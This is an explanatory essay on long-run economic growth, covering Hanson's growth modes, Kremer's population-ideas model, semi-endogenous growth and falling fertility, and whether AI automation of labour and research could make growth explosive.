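Hanson describes long periods of steady growth, which he calls modes. Each lasts until a much faster one overtakes it, and none reaches infinite output. His preferred version fits three modes to output since two million BCE and lets each transition be sudden or gradual. For comparison, he adds the growth of the largest animal brains as an earlier mode.

| Mode | Time to double | Became dominant | Speed-up over the previous mode |
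|---|---|---|---|
| Brain size | 34 million years | 550 million BCE | |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE | about 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | about 140 times |

Hanson then asked what would follow if the next transition resembled the earlier ones. Dividing the economy's 6.3-year doubling time by each of the three speed-ups gives new doubling times of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. In his illustration, the new mode becomes noticeable in 2041. Within six years, the economy grows by a larger factor than it had in the previous two million years.

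Three speed-ups are too few to support a precise estimate of the new growth rate, though Hanson called his estimate remarkably precise. If the speed-ups are independent draws from one fixed distribution, which is roughly what he assumes, the chance that a fourth falls between the smallest and largest of the first three is only one half. The first speed-up also compares brains with economies. If we leave it out, the chance that a new speed-up falls between the remaining two is one third. Both figures assume that another transition happens, and a list of past transitions gives little idea of how likely that is.

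The estimate also depends on how the modes are combined. In a simpler version, Hanson added four exponential terms together. The industrial mode then has a doubling time of 15 years, and an extra mode with a doubling time of 58 years appears between farming and industry. Depending on which earlier transition the next transition resembles, the next mode's doubling time would be 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years, an 80-fold range.

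The predicted timing is even vaguer. If the industrial era brings as much growth as the hunting or farming era did, the preferred version puts the start of the next growth mode in 1976 or 1996, before Hanson wrote the paper. Other ways of counting give 2067, 2072, 2075 or 2120.

Hanson tested both versions by using data up to 1900 to forecast growth over the 20th century. The simpler version forecast that output would grow 35-fold, and in his data it grew 37-fold. This was a success, although he had chosen to use four terms after seeing the whole series. The preferred version forecast only 22-fold growth.

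The preferred version has also predicted growth poorly since. It treats the world as halfway through a slow transition to a full industrial growth rate of about 12% a year. Growth should therefore have risen noticeably by now, but it was a little lower in the 2010s than in the 2000s and has been lower again in the 2020s.

### What a good fit can show

Hanson's modes fit his output series for the last two million years with an average error of less than 2%, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004. The modes have more adjustable numbers, so they ought to fit better. Roodman's hyperbola also fits the data well from 10,000 BCE onward. His statistical tests firmly reject the idea, which hardly anyone defends, that growth was constant over that whole period.

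The two accounts differ greatly in how much warning there would be before an acceleration. On a hyperbola, the growth rate rises gradually, so there should be plenty of warning. In Hanson's account, growth can stay steady for a long time and then jump. In his illustration, the new mode raises the growth rate by less than 0.4% of its previous value in 2040, and by 6% in 2041. The 2041 increase would raise a growth rate of 3.5% to about 3.7%, which nobody could tell apart from an ordinary good year.

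The past 60 years of slowing growth are therefore strong evidence against the view that the economy still follows a smooth hyperbola. Christiano suggested weighting periods by how much the economy grew, which gives these decades a lot of weight because the economy became nearly nine times as large between 1960 and 2019. By Roodman's estimates, its growth rate should have more than tripled over that period, but it fell by about a quarter.

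Roodman points out that growth has slowed before and then picked up again. The longest slowdown in his data is the first millennium CE, but the economy grew by only half in that time, so the equation predicts only a small rise in the growth rate. The figure for 1 CE is also so uncertain that this slowdown may never have happened. The present slowdown is much better documented, and the economy has grown far more during it.

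The same 60 years are much weaker evidence against a sudden jump with a new cause, because we would expect steady growth before such a jump anyway. But they don't make a jump likely either, and two or three earlier transitions are too few to show that another is due. Von Foerster's curve fitted nearly two thousand years of population estimates and failed because people began to have smaller families, a change no one could have predicted from the data up to 1958. To judge whether growth will accelerate again, we need to know what made it accelerate before and whether that cause still operates.

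## Why did growth stop speeding up, and where is it heading without advanced AI?

The best-known explanation for the long acceleration is a feedback loop in which more people have more ideas, better ideas raise output, and higher output supports more people. Higher output stopped leading to more people when people in richer countries began to have fewer children. Incomes have kept growing since then, but this has required research effort to grow much faster than the population, which can't go on indefinitely.

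### How more people led to more people

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, turned the loop into equations. An idea differs from a field or a tool because any number of people can use it at once. Inventing the plough takes the same effort whether a thousand farmers will use it or a million. Kremer assumed that each person has the same small chance of inventing something, so twice as many people make twice as many inventions, and everyone can use all of them. The growth rate of technology, $A$, is then proportional to the number of people, $L$:

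$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = cL$$

where $c$ is inventiveness per person.

The other half of the loop resembles the model of medieval England. Income per person is $A(Z/L)^{\alpha}$, where $Z$ is land and $\alpha$ measures how much land matters. When better technology lifts income above subsistence, the population grows until income is back where it was. If $\alpha$ is a third, which Kremer considered a generous estimate, technology that is 1% better ends up supporting about 3% more people. In general, population grows $1/\alpha$ times as fast as technology:

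$$\frac{1}{L}\frac{dL}{dt} = \frac{c}{\alpha}L$$

This is hyperbolic growth with $b$ = 1, the curve that von Foerster had fitted to population and Kremer had explained.

The population that matters in this theory is everyone in contact with one another, however indirectly, so the theory doesn't imply that populous countries should be rich. Kremer pointed out that Belgium had fewer people than Zaire but could use inventions from everywhere and had the skills and institutions to do so.

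Kremer first tested the theory on world population since one million BCE. Each additional billion people was associated with annual population growth about 0.5 percentage points higher, and population size accounted for 92% of the variation in growth rates. Garfinkel found the early figures doubtful. Kremer had anticipated this objection, arguing that random errors would count against the theory, because underestimating the population in one year exaggerates the growth that follows and so makes small populations appear to grow faster. He got nearly the same result using only the data since 200 BCE. But he acknowledged that fluctuations in the most recent data drive this result, so it provides little evidence about antiquity.

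His second test compares regions rather than using a time series. Around 10,000 BCE the ice caps melted, and rising seas flooded the land bridges that had connected the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. These regions then had almost no contact for more than 11,000 years. If they began with similar technology and population density, the largest region had the most inventors and should have pulled ahead.

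| Region | Land (million km²) | People around 1500 | People per km² | Density in Kremer's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 million | 4.85 | 4.85 (fitted) |
| Americas | 38 | 14 million | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 200,000 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 1,200 to 5,000 | 0.018 to 0.074 | 0.031 |

Technology followed the same order. The Americas had farming and cities, while the Australians were hunter-gatherers. The Tasmanians lacked the boomerang and had lost the ability to make bone tools. On Flinders Island, a much smaller island nearby, the population died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut the island off. Kremer calculated that if technology had nothing to do with population, the four inhabited regions would have had a 1 in 24 chance of ending up in this order.

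That is suggestive, but four regions are a small sample, and they differed in more than size. For example, a larger landmass has more wild plants and animals worth domesticating, which could produce the same ranking. The model is also wrong about the Americas by a factor of six. It matches the Old World only if population has about six times as strong an effect as in Kremer's own world data. He thought poor estimates of early populations and differences in the land might explain part of this. The comparison is decent evidence that small, isolated groups invent less, but much weaker evidence that growth is exactly proportional to population.

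### How rising incomes broke the loop

In the simplest version of the model, nobody ever gets richer, because population catches up with technology immediately. In reality, families can have only so many children, which limits how fast population can grow. If $\alpha$ is a third and technology improves by 0.1% a year, population growth of 0.3% a year is enough to keep incomes flat. If technology improves by 1% a year, keeping incomes flat would take population growth of 3% a year, which is faster than world population has ever grown. So once technology improves fast enough, incomes have to rise.

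At low incomes, people who become better off have more surviving children, but at higher incomes they have fewer. Kremer lists several reasons economists have proposed for this reversal. When wages are higher, parents give up more income by spending time raising children, especially as women's pay rises relative to men's. Parents with more schooling also tend to have smaller families. The change from many births and early deaths to few births and long lives is called the demographic transition.

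Kremer's fuller model assumes the reversal, based on surveys of the evidence, rather than predicting it. Given the reversal, faster growth eventually ends the loop by raising incomes to the level at which families get smaller, which slows population growth.

The transition came at different times in different countries. Davidson dates the end of the loop to around 1880, but world population growth kept rising until 1968, because death rates were falling in poorer countries where families were still large. This helps explain why world output kept accelerating long after growth in the United States had become steady.

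A richer economy can still pay for more research by employing a larger share of its people as researchers. But greater wealth no longer leads to a larger population, and without more people there is no reason to expect growth to stay hyperbolic.

### Was the Industrial Revolution a one-off?

Several other explanations of modern growth don't need the loop. One is that coal freed the economy from its dependence on land, as it did in England. Another is that secure property rights and patents made it worthwhile to invent things. In its survey of work on fertility, *The End of Economic Growth?* (Jones, 2022) mentions a third group of theories, which give education a key role. In these theories, once new technology makes schooling pay, parents have fewer children and educate each one more, so incomes begin to grow faster at about the time population growth slows.

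Each of these changes can happen fully only once. Coal can't replace firewood and horses a second time, and school enrollment can't rise further once every child attends. Growth would rise from almost nothing to a new rate and stay there, which is roughly what happened in the United States.

Kremer's data can't settle whether there was a sudden change in 1800. He found no clear sign of one in the full series, but he did find one when he ended the series in 1960. He thought it plausible that inventiveness had risen around 1800, either because society had changed or because a group of related inventions came together.

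The one-off explanations better explain why growth took off in England and in that century. England had a tiny share of the world's people, and Kremer's equations include nothing specific to it. But the feedback loop between population and ideas better explains why nothing similar happened 5,000 years earlier, when the world had few people to come up with ideas. Both explanations could easily be partly right.

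Under both explanations, we should expect growth not to speed up again this century unless something new happens. If the loop caused the earlier acceleration, anything that replaced the missing people, such as machines able to do their work, might make growth speed up again. If the Industrial Revolution was a one-off, we have much less reason to expect this, and would have to judge the new technology on its own merits.

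### Why steady growth takes more and more researchers

Kremer's simplest equation has another problem. World population has more than tripled since 1950, so technology should now be improving more than three times as fast. It isn't. Charles Jones had proposed a more general equation in the early 1990s, which Kremer also used in the later parts of his paper:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta L^{\lambda}A^{1-\beta}$$

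Here $L$ is the number of researchers and $\delta$ is a constant. The exponent $\lambda$ is below 1 if researchers partly duplicate one another's work. The last exponent contains $\beta$, which measures how quickly progress gets harder as technology improves. Dividing by $A$ gives the growth rate:

$$g = \delta L^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$$

More researchers raise $g$, and better technology lowers it. For $g$ to stay constant, the two effects have to cancel out. If the number of researchers grows at rate $n$, $L^{\lambda}$ grows at $\lambda n$, while $A^{\beta}$ grows at $\beta g$. Setting these equal gives the long-run rate:

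$$g = \frac{\lambda n}{\beta}$$

Economists call this semi-endogenous growth. The long-run rate depends on how fast the number of researchers grows, not on how many there are. If a government doubled the number of researchers once, technology would improve faster for a while and remain more advanced than it would have been otherwise, but its growth would return to the old rate.

Jones gives $\lambda$ = 1 and $\beta$ = 3 as values that fit the evidence. The table uses these values for an economy whose technology now improves by 1% a year.

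| Growth in number of researchers | Technology growth after 50 years | After 100 years | Technology after 100 years (today = 1) | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 0.56% | 0.44% | 1.83 | Grows 0.33% a year |
| 0 | 0.40% | 0.25% | 1.59 | Keeps improving, ever more slowly |
| −1% a year | 0.28% | 0.13% | 1.43 | Never exceeds 1.59 |

Growth slows even in the top row, because keeping it at 1% would require the number of researchers to grow by 3% a year. With a constant number of researchers, the growth rate after $t$ years is $g_0/(1+\beta g_0 t)$, where $g_0$ is today's rate, so the rate halves in 33 years. Even after a century, technology in the top row is only 28% better than in the bottom row.

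The estimates of $\beta$ come from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They measured research productivity, which is the growth rate of a technology divided by the number of researchers working on it. The number of transistors on a computer chip has doubled about every two years for decades, but keeping up that pace takes 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity for chips therefore fell by about 6.8% a year, according to The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017). For the American economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity falls by a little over 5% a year, halving about every 13 years.

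The rates of decline for chips and for the whole economy look similar, but chips improved far more, so ideas for better chips have become harder to find only slowly relative to the progress made. If $\lambda$ is 1, research productivity falls at $\beta$ times the rate of progress. For chips, doubling every two years is growth of about 35% a year, compounded continuously, so $\beta$ is only about 0.2. Across the economy, productivity grows by a percent or two a year, and $\beta$ is about 3.

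Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short comment on the study, objects to the word "harder" and questions why anyone should regard steady exponential growth as normal. After 25 doublings, chips were about 32 million times as dense as in the early 1970s, so it is not surprising that the next doubling takes many more people than the first. The objection to the wording is fair, but it doesn't change the practical conclusion that steady growth has needed ever more researchers.

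Kremer's earlier estimates were far more optimistic. With his values, $\lambda$ = 1.2 and $\beta$ = 0.6, population growth of 1% a year can sustain technology growth of 2% a year forever, six times the rate in the table's top row. But he got them by assuming that modern growth had already settled at its long-run rate, with research growing only as fast as the population. Bloom and colleagues show that research grew much faster, so Jones's values are better supported.

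American incomes could keep growing by nearly 2% a year while population growth slowed because the country put a rising share of its people and money into research. That share can't rise forever. If 1% of people are researchers today, and the number of researchers has to double every 13 years while the population stays constant, everyone would be a researcher in 86 years.

The limit is further away for the world as a whole. Ideas cross borders, so Jones notes that the relevant population is that of all the countries that produce them, which may eventually include the whole world. Many people in China, India and Africa who could have become researchers never had the chance. As more people there get it, the number of researchers can grow faster than the world's population for some decades yet.

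### Fewer people

Women now have 2.3 children on average, down from 3.3 around 1990, according to the United Nations' *WPP2024 Key Messages* (2024). The United Nations (2024) expects 10.2 billion people in 2100, slightly below the peak in the 2080s and 700 million fewer than it expected a decade earlier. The population was 8.2 billion in 2024, so it would grow by an average of about 0.3% a year until 2100. Between 1950 and 1973, population growth contributed about 2 percentage points a year to world economic growth.

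The decline may come much sooner. In an August 2026 paper, the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick argue that world fertility has already fallen below the replacement rate, the number of births that keeps a population constant in the long run. They expect the population to peak in 2056 (Aris, 2026, *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*). They put the peak at 9 billion people, and found fertility trending downward in 219 countries and territories, with no clear sign of a lasting recovery in any of them (红星新闻, 2026, *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年*, a Chinese news report). This forecast comes from one model and differs from the UN's, but the UN has already had to lower its own forecast.

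Jones calculated that if the population shrinks by 1% a year and technology starts out growing at 1%, income per person would level off at 60 to 90% above today's. About half of that gain would come in the first 50 to 75 years. In older growth theories, where ideas don't get harder to find, income would level off at 170% above today's. Jones calls this outcome the Empty Planet, because living standards stop rising while the population dwindles.

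Total output does much worse than income per person. After a century at the rates in the bottom row of the table, people would be 43% richer, but there would be 63% fewer of them, so the world economy would be about half its present size. The UN projects nothing like this by 2100. If population peaks early, though, its decline would hold down GWP growth for the last four decades of the century.

Birth rates could recover. Jones mentions research suggesting that they might rise as the status of women improves, and he notes that groups with large families make up a growing share of the population. Ultra-Orthodox women in Israel, for example, have averaged more than seven children in recent decades. But a baby born in 2050 is unlikely to publish research before 2075, so even a strong recovery would have little effect on technology this century.

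### Catch-up and the forecasts to 2100

Most people live in countries that could still grow by adopting technology and methods already used in the most advanced economies, but how much this will add to growth is uncertain. Liu and McKibbin (2025), in *Long-Term Projections of the World Economy*, found that forecasters broadly agree about rich countries but disagree a lot about poor ones. Since 1960, income per person has risen nearly tenfold in upper-middle-income countries and fourfold in rich ones, but has hardly risen in the poorest. Grouping countries by their 2024 incomes exaggerates this contrast, because poor countries that grew quickly are no longer in the poorest group.

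In *An Econometric Model of International Long-run Growth Dynamics*, Müller, Stock and Watson (2019) used data for 113 countries from 1900 to 2017 to estimate how fast income gaps between countries close. A typical gap takes between 78 and 502 years to halve. At that speed, catch-up lasts well beyond 2100 but adds little to growth in any one year. They expect countries outside the OECD to grow only about 0.4 percentage points a year faster than its members.

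Their central forecast is that world income per person will grow by 2.0% a year over the next century, with a two-thirds chance that the rate will be between 1.1% and 3.0%. Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus (2018) compared a survey of experts with a statistical method in *Uncertainty in Forecasts of Long-Run Economic Growth*. Their median forecast for per-person growth up to 2100 is 2.1% a year, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points, so the likely range is nearly the same.

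Adding the UN's projected population growth of 0.3% a year gives GWP growth of about 2.3% a year, compared with about 3% since 1900. If the uncertainty in the forecast by Müller and colleagues follows a bell curve, the chance of averaging more than 3% is about one in four, and the chance of matching the postwar boom's 5% is well under 1%.

Other forecasters are more pessimistic. A 2023 study led by Matthew Burgess of the University of Colorado used two models and found that growth would be slower than most economists expected. Economists' worst case might turn out to be the best case, according to the university's account, *Study suggests 21st century economic growth will be slower than expected* (2023). Burgess still expects the world to become richer and more equal. Liu and McKibbin found general agreement that growth per person will keep slowing as populations age, technology advances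 more slowly, investment weakens and education levels stop rising.

Semi-endogenous growth theory also suggests that growth of 2% per person is somewhat too high for the end of the century. Müller and colleagues extrapolate from a period when research effort rose much faster than population, which must eventually end, but their model does not include this limit. They also found that the data provide little information about how much the underlying growth rate can drift over time. When they allowed more drift, the range widened and the central forecast fell, because growth in rich countries had slowed over the previous 25 years.

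These forecasts are much less useful for judging how likely explosive growth is. A model fitted to the years since 1900 will give 30% growth almost no chance, since nothing close to it happened then. Liu and McKibbin explain that long-term projections usually leave out major technological breakthroughs on purpose, because forecasters expect some to occur but have no good way to predict what they will be.

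## How could machines that do human work restart the acceleration?

If machines could do everything people do at work, the workforce could grow as fast as factories could build machines. That could speed up economic growth even if research continued at its current pace. The size of the speedup depends on how soon a machine produces enough to pay for another one. If an automated economy needed as much capital for each dollar of output as today's economy does, investment alone would make it grow by less than 2% a year.

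### Why investment can't sustain growth today

The standard model of investment and growth is the one that the economist Robert Solow published in 1956. It takes the production function $Y = AK^{\alpha}L^{1-\alpha}$ and adds a rule for capital. People save and invest a share $s$ of output, while a share $\delta$ of the existing capital wears out each year:

$$\frac{dK}{dt} = sY - \delta K$$

Dividing by $K$ gives the growth rate of capital, $s(Y/K) - \delta$. Suppose people save 20% of output, capital is worth three years' output, and 5% of capital wears out each year. Capital then grows by 0.20/3 − 0.05, or about 1.7% a year. If labor and technology stay the same and $\alpha$ is a third, output grows only a third as fast, at about 0.6% a year.

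Because capital grows faster than output, replacing worn-out capital takes a rising share of what people save. Growth stops when capital is worth four years' output, since replacements then use up all saving. By then output is only 15% higher than at the start. If people saved 40% instead, output would rise by 63% in total and then stop growing. In Solow's model, growth can continue only if the population grows or technology improves, and the model doesn't explain why either would happen.

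### What changes when machines can replace workers

Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, reviewed the economic models of full automation. The simplest case is a machine that can replace a worker in any job:

$$Y = qK + wL$$

Here $q$ is what a unit of capital produces in a year and $w$ is what a worker produces. An extra machine always adds $q$, however many machines there are already, because it doesn't need a worker to run it. As machines multiply, human work becomes a negligible part of the total, and output is close to $qK$. The rule for capital then gives the growth rate of the whole economy:

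$$g = sq - \delta$$

Nothing on the right-hand side falls as the economy grows, so growth can continue without more people or better technology, though it may be slow. If capital is still worth three years' output, $q$ is a third, and the economy grows by 1.7% a year, the same rate as capital in the first example.

For growth of 30%, $sq$ would have to be 0.35. If $q$ is a third, people would have to save 105% of output, which is impossible. If they save 20%, $q$ has to be 1.75, so a machine has to produce output worth its own price in about seven months. The table shows how quickly machines would have to do this under other assumptions.

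| Growth per year | 20% saved, 5% wears out | 40% saved, 5% wears out | 20% saved, 30% wears out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 30 months | 60 months | 7 months |
| 10% | 16 months | 32 months | 6 months |
| 30% | 7 months | 14 months | 4 months |

The last column is relevant because computers don't last long. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, assumes in its *GATE* growth model (2025) that 30% of computing hardware wears out each year. It based this rate on a supercomputer whose processors ran for 2.8 years on average before failing.

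Automation could raise saving by shifting income towards the owners of machines, since people who live on income from capital save more than people who live mainly on wages. But people who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save. Even if people saved 40% of their income, growth of 30% a year would require machines that produce enough to repay their price in little more than a year. Whether factories could copy themselves that fast depends partly on engineering and physics.

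### Better machines and imperfect substitutes

If machines improve, $q$ rises and so does the growth rate. Trammell and Korinek give the example of robots that double in number in one year and triple in the next. At an ordinary pace of progress, the acceleration would take a long time. If growth starts at 1.7%, as in the example above, and $q$ improves by 2% a year, growth reaches 13% after 50 years and 30% after 84. If $q$ improves by 10% a year, growth reaches 30% after 17 years.

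Machines could restart the acceleration without being perfect substitutes for people. According to Trammell and Korinek, it depends on whether the elasticity of substitution σ between capital and labor, which most estimates today put at 1 or lower, rises above 1. Above 1, output per machine falls as machines multiply, but never below a certain floor. That floor can still be too low to keep the stock of machines growing. If σ is 2 and people and machines start out equally important, output per machine can fall to a quarter of its initial level. If it started at a third of the machine's value a year, it would fall to a twelfth, and saving 20% of output would no longer cover 5% annual wear. Trammell and Korinek allow for this exception by excluding machines that replicate too slowly.

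Machines might restart the acceleration even if they replaced people only in making other machines. Suppose the stock of machines grows by 30% a year, but consumer goods still need human labor and capital's share in producing them is a third. Consumption would then grow by 10% a year. This depends on σ being exactly 1 for consumer goods. If it were lower, the need for human labor would eventually slow the growth of consumption.

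Land and other natural resources also affect growth, because nobody can produce more of them. Their owners receive less than 5% of income, so Trammell and Korinek consider an economy in which automation raises capital's share from 33% to 95% and resource owners get the rest. In the long run, output growth equals TFP growth divided by one minus capital's share. If TFP grows 1% a year, automation would raise output growth from 1.5% to 20% a year.

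However, growth would take a very long time to reach that long-run rate. With the same saving and wear as before, it would start at 2.6% and reach only about 8% after 75 years. A model can therefore predict 20% growth eventually but much less this century.

Full automation could also arrive without a breakthrough that makes machines cheap. Suppose a machine could do any job but cost $1 million. As wages rose, firms would eventually find it worth buying. In one of the review's models, if $\alpha$ is a third, this happens when capital per worker reaches half the machine's price. By *GATE*'s figures, the world has about $125,000 of capital per worker, so a machine that cost less than $250,000 would already be worth buying. The $1 million machine would become worth buying in 70 years if capital per worker grew by 2% a year.

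But a machine that is only just worth buying doesn't produce fast growth. If capital is worth three years' output and earns a third of income, such a machine takes nine years to pay for itself. Such machines would have to become much cheaper or more productive before the economy could grow by even 10% a year.

### Hanson's jump from 4% to 45%

In 2001, Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, tried to put numbers on the change. Computers in the model can either help workers or replace them, and they keep getting cheaper at a steady rate. The growth rate of output is

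$$g = \frac{g_A + hn + cp}{1 - k - c}$$

where $g_A$ is the growth rate of general technology, $n$ is population growth, and $p$ is the rate at which computers get cheaper. The weights $h$, $c$ and $k$ measure how much human labor, computers and other capital matter in production.

Hanson assumed that technology grows 1% a year, population grows 1.5% a year, and computer prices halve every two years, which makes $p$ about 35%. Before computers can replace people, $h$ is 0.25, $c$ is 0.02 and $k$ is 0.5. Growth is then 2.07/0.48, or 4.3% a year, and the economy doubles every 16 years. Once computers take over human work, the weight on human labor shifts to computers, so $h$ falls to zero and $c$ rises to 0.27. Growth rises to 10.4/0.23, or 45% a year, and the economy doubles every 18 months.

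Almost all of the jump comes from falling computer prices. If prices stopped falling after the switch, growth would be 4.3%, the same as before. If they halved every ten years, it would be about 12%. The model therefore relies on computers getting cheaper very fast even after they make up most of the world's workforce.

Hanson called the estimate conservative, because in the model faster growth doesn't speed up technology and doubling every input yields less than double the output. But he also assumed that nothing wears out and that new machines are ready as soon as someone pays for them, which makes the model's growth faster. In a version where humans keep some jobs, the economy still doubles every 27 months.

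### How cheap an AI worker would have to be

*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) gives three reasons why AI might make growth ten times as fast. AI could speed up research, the number of AI workers could grow very quickly, and rapid automation could cause a large one-time rise in output.

To test the second reason by itself, they held technology constant and asked how cheap an AI worker would have to be for the economy to grow by 30% a year. In their model, investors can buy either AI workers or ordinary capital. Using American figures for capital and labor, and ignoring wear, they found that the cost of an AI worker in dollars, $c$, must satisfy

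$$c \le 150{,}000 \times s^{10/7}$$

If people save 20% of output, an AI worker can cost up to $15,000. If they save 40%, it can cost about $40,000.

Erdil and Besiroglu estimated the actual cost of an AI worker at about $15,000, so a saving rate of 20% only just meets their condition for 30% growth. The estimate assumes that AI software is as efficient as the human brain, and that the brain does about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. If the brain does ten times as many, an AI worker costs $150,000, and people would have to invest everything they produce to meet the condition. But the price of computing has been halving about every two and a half years, and at that pace it would fall tenfold in a little over eight years.

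The $15,000 seems to be the cost of a year's computing, but the formula requires the price of the equipment. Erdil and Besiroglu's figures are for a $30,000 chip that does the work of about 1.6 brains, so each AI worker needs about $19,000 worth of chips. That raises the necessary saving rate from 20% to about 23%, not counting electricity. Wear matters more, because if AI workers and other capital wear out by 30% a year, people have to save 40%, which they note some East Asian countries have done.

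The calculation also left out robots. A spot-welding robot costs around $100,000, and if every AI worker needed one in addition to its computing, people would have to save more than 80% of output. Robots can work several shifts and would probably get cheaper as factories made more of them. Still, the calculation is much more convincing for work done on a computer than for building houses or nursing patients.

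Another difficulty is that AI workers would add to production without adding human customers. Twice as many people can buy twice as many of the same goods, but if only the number of AI workers doubles, each person has to consume more. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that the rich already consume far more than the average person, so raising everyone to their standard would multiply output without any new technology. World output is about $13,000 per person, and fifteen years of 30% annual growth would bring it to almost $700,000. Their reply is plausible for much of that increase, but further growth would depend increasingly on new or better products.

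### What GATE adds

Hanson's model and Erdil and Besiroglu's calculation take the arrival of human-level machines as given. Epoch AI's GATE model also simulates how investment might produce them. In GATE, investment buys chips and pays for research into better chips and software. The chips and software together determine "effective compute", or computing power adjusted for how efficiently the software uses it. With more effective compute, developers can train AI that does a larger share of tasks and run more copies of it as digital workers. Those workers raise output, and part of the extra output pays for more chips and research.

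In the model, a single planner chooses how much the world consumes and invests to make people as well off as possible over time. Total factor productivity (TFP) stays constant, so growth comes from more capital and more digital workers, and AI does not speed up invention in the rest of the economy. The elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is about 0.6, so human tasks remain essential until AI can do them.

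Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, reported that with the default settings, growth can exceed 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of tasks, and it passes 30% when AI can do 50 to 70%. They then added three obstacles: AI developers capture only part of the benefit of their research, investors don't know how much work AI will be able to do, and workers can't move to other tasks when AI takes over theirs. With all three, growth is 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks and still becomes explosive around full automation.

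With its default settings, the model also predicts that the world economy will grow by 23% in 2027. Potlogea and Ho called this far too aggressive, and growth of about 3% in 2026 is consistent with their judgment. The model's planner would have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, almost a quarter of world output, when one of the largest real commitments was $500 billion. Adding the first two obstacles reduces the planner's investment to about 15% of output. Potlogea and Ho could not say what mainly explains the rest of the gap. They took this gap as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but accepted that the model might be wrong in ways that investors can see.

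The second explanation seems at least as likely. The model ranks all tasks on one scale of difficulty, without distinguishing office work from physical work. It also leaves out competition between companies and any shortage of training data. Its estimate of the computing needed for full automation comes from rough comparisons with the human brain and evolution, with an allowed range of 10<sup>33</sup> to 10<sup>41</sup> operations. GATE is useful for showing that investment could speed up automation and growth together, but its dates deserve little weight.

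### Does the conclusion just restate the assumption?

The main objection to all these models is that they assume machines can do human work, which is the hard part. If machines can do any job and investors can buy as many as they like, labor is no longer scarce, and fast growth needs only a high enough return. Davidson found that many growth models predict explosive growth once capital substitutes very well for labor, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the details of one model. But this agreement is no evidence that such machines will exist, because all of those models assume they will.

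Some newer work tries to explain automation instead of assuming it. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), the share of tasks that machines can do grows as the economy accumulates data and capital. Either one alone produces only limited growth, but together they reinforce each other until machines do nearly all the work. This partly answers the objection, though the model still assumes that enough data will let machines do almost any task.

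A stronger reply is that growth could rise long before automation is complete. Erdil and Besiroglu's third argument is about this case. If people are still needed for a share $f$ of tasks, and machines do the rest in unlimited quantity, output rises by a factor of

$$f^{-1/(1-\sigma)}$$

If a tenth of tasks are left for workers and σ is 0.5, output rises 100-fold. Workers who move into the remaining tasks can do ten times as much of each one, and output rises another tenfold because everything else has become abundant. A 100-fold rise works out to growth of 58% a year if it takes ten years, or about 10% a year if it takes fifty.

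The same formula helps explain GATE's results. With σ at 0.6, automating 30% of tasks can multiply output by about 2.5, provided buildings and equipment keep up. If the automation takes four years, output grows by about 25% a year, but if it takes twenty, output grows by less than 5% a year. GATE's result of 20% growth with 30% of tasks automated therefore depends on the automation happening within a few years.

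Unlimited machine work is also a generous assumption. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that all the world's computers could run at most 100 million AI workers as capable as people, compared with a human workforce of 3.6 billion. So even if the software had existed, there was too little hardware for gains on this scale.

The reply shows that modest acceleration doesn't require full automation, but growth of 30% would still require very fast change. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, agree that AI's abilities are growing explosively, but they consider growth above 10% in advanced economies extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They think 4 to 5% is more reasonable to expect, and leave open what might happen by 2080 or 2100.

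## Does automating research make growth explosive?

Automating research could make growth explosive, but only if AI improves faster than further improvements become harder to find. Most estimates for AI software alone are close to that threshold. Explosive growth looks more likely if AI also speeds up the design of computer chips and a richer economy buys more of them.

The models in the previous section mostly left out invention. If AI systems can do research, a richer economy could again support more inventors, as it did before birth rates fell.

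### Why self-improving AI could still slow down

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine smarter than any person could design even better machines, which would "unquestionably" lead to an "intelligence explosion". *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) points out that an explosion isn't certain, because each improvement may be harder to find than the one before.

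Suppose AI does all the research on AI software, using a fixed number of chips. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. But the next doubling takes more work, and β determines how much more. If β is 3, as it is for the economy as a whole, the next doubling takes eight times as much work. With twice as many researchers, that doubling takes four times as long as the last one, so progress slows. If β is 0.5, the next doubling takes 1.4 times as much work and 71% as long, so progress keeps accelerating. If β is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time.

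This example assumes that researchers never duplicate one another's work, so λ is 1. More generally, the outcome depends on the returns to research, λ/β, which is the number of times the software's efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if the returns are above 1 and slows if they are below 1.

### The condition for explosive growth

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, extended this reasoning to the whole economy. By explosive growth they mean growth that keeps accelerating, whether or not it has reached 30% a year. In their model, it happens if

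$$f_Y + \frac{f_S}{\beta_S} + \frac{f_H}{\beta_H} + \frac{f_A}{(1-\alpha)\beta_A} > 1$$

Each $f$ is the share of tasks that AI does in one activity: $f_Y$ in producing goods and services, $f_S$ in research on AI software, $f_H$ in research on computer hardware, and $f_A$ in research on all other technology. Each $\beta$ measures how quickly progress gets harder in the corresponding kind of research, and $\alpha$ is capital's share of income.

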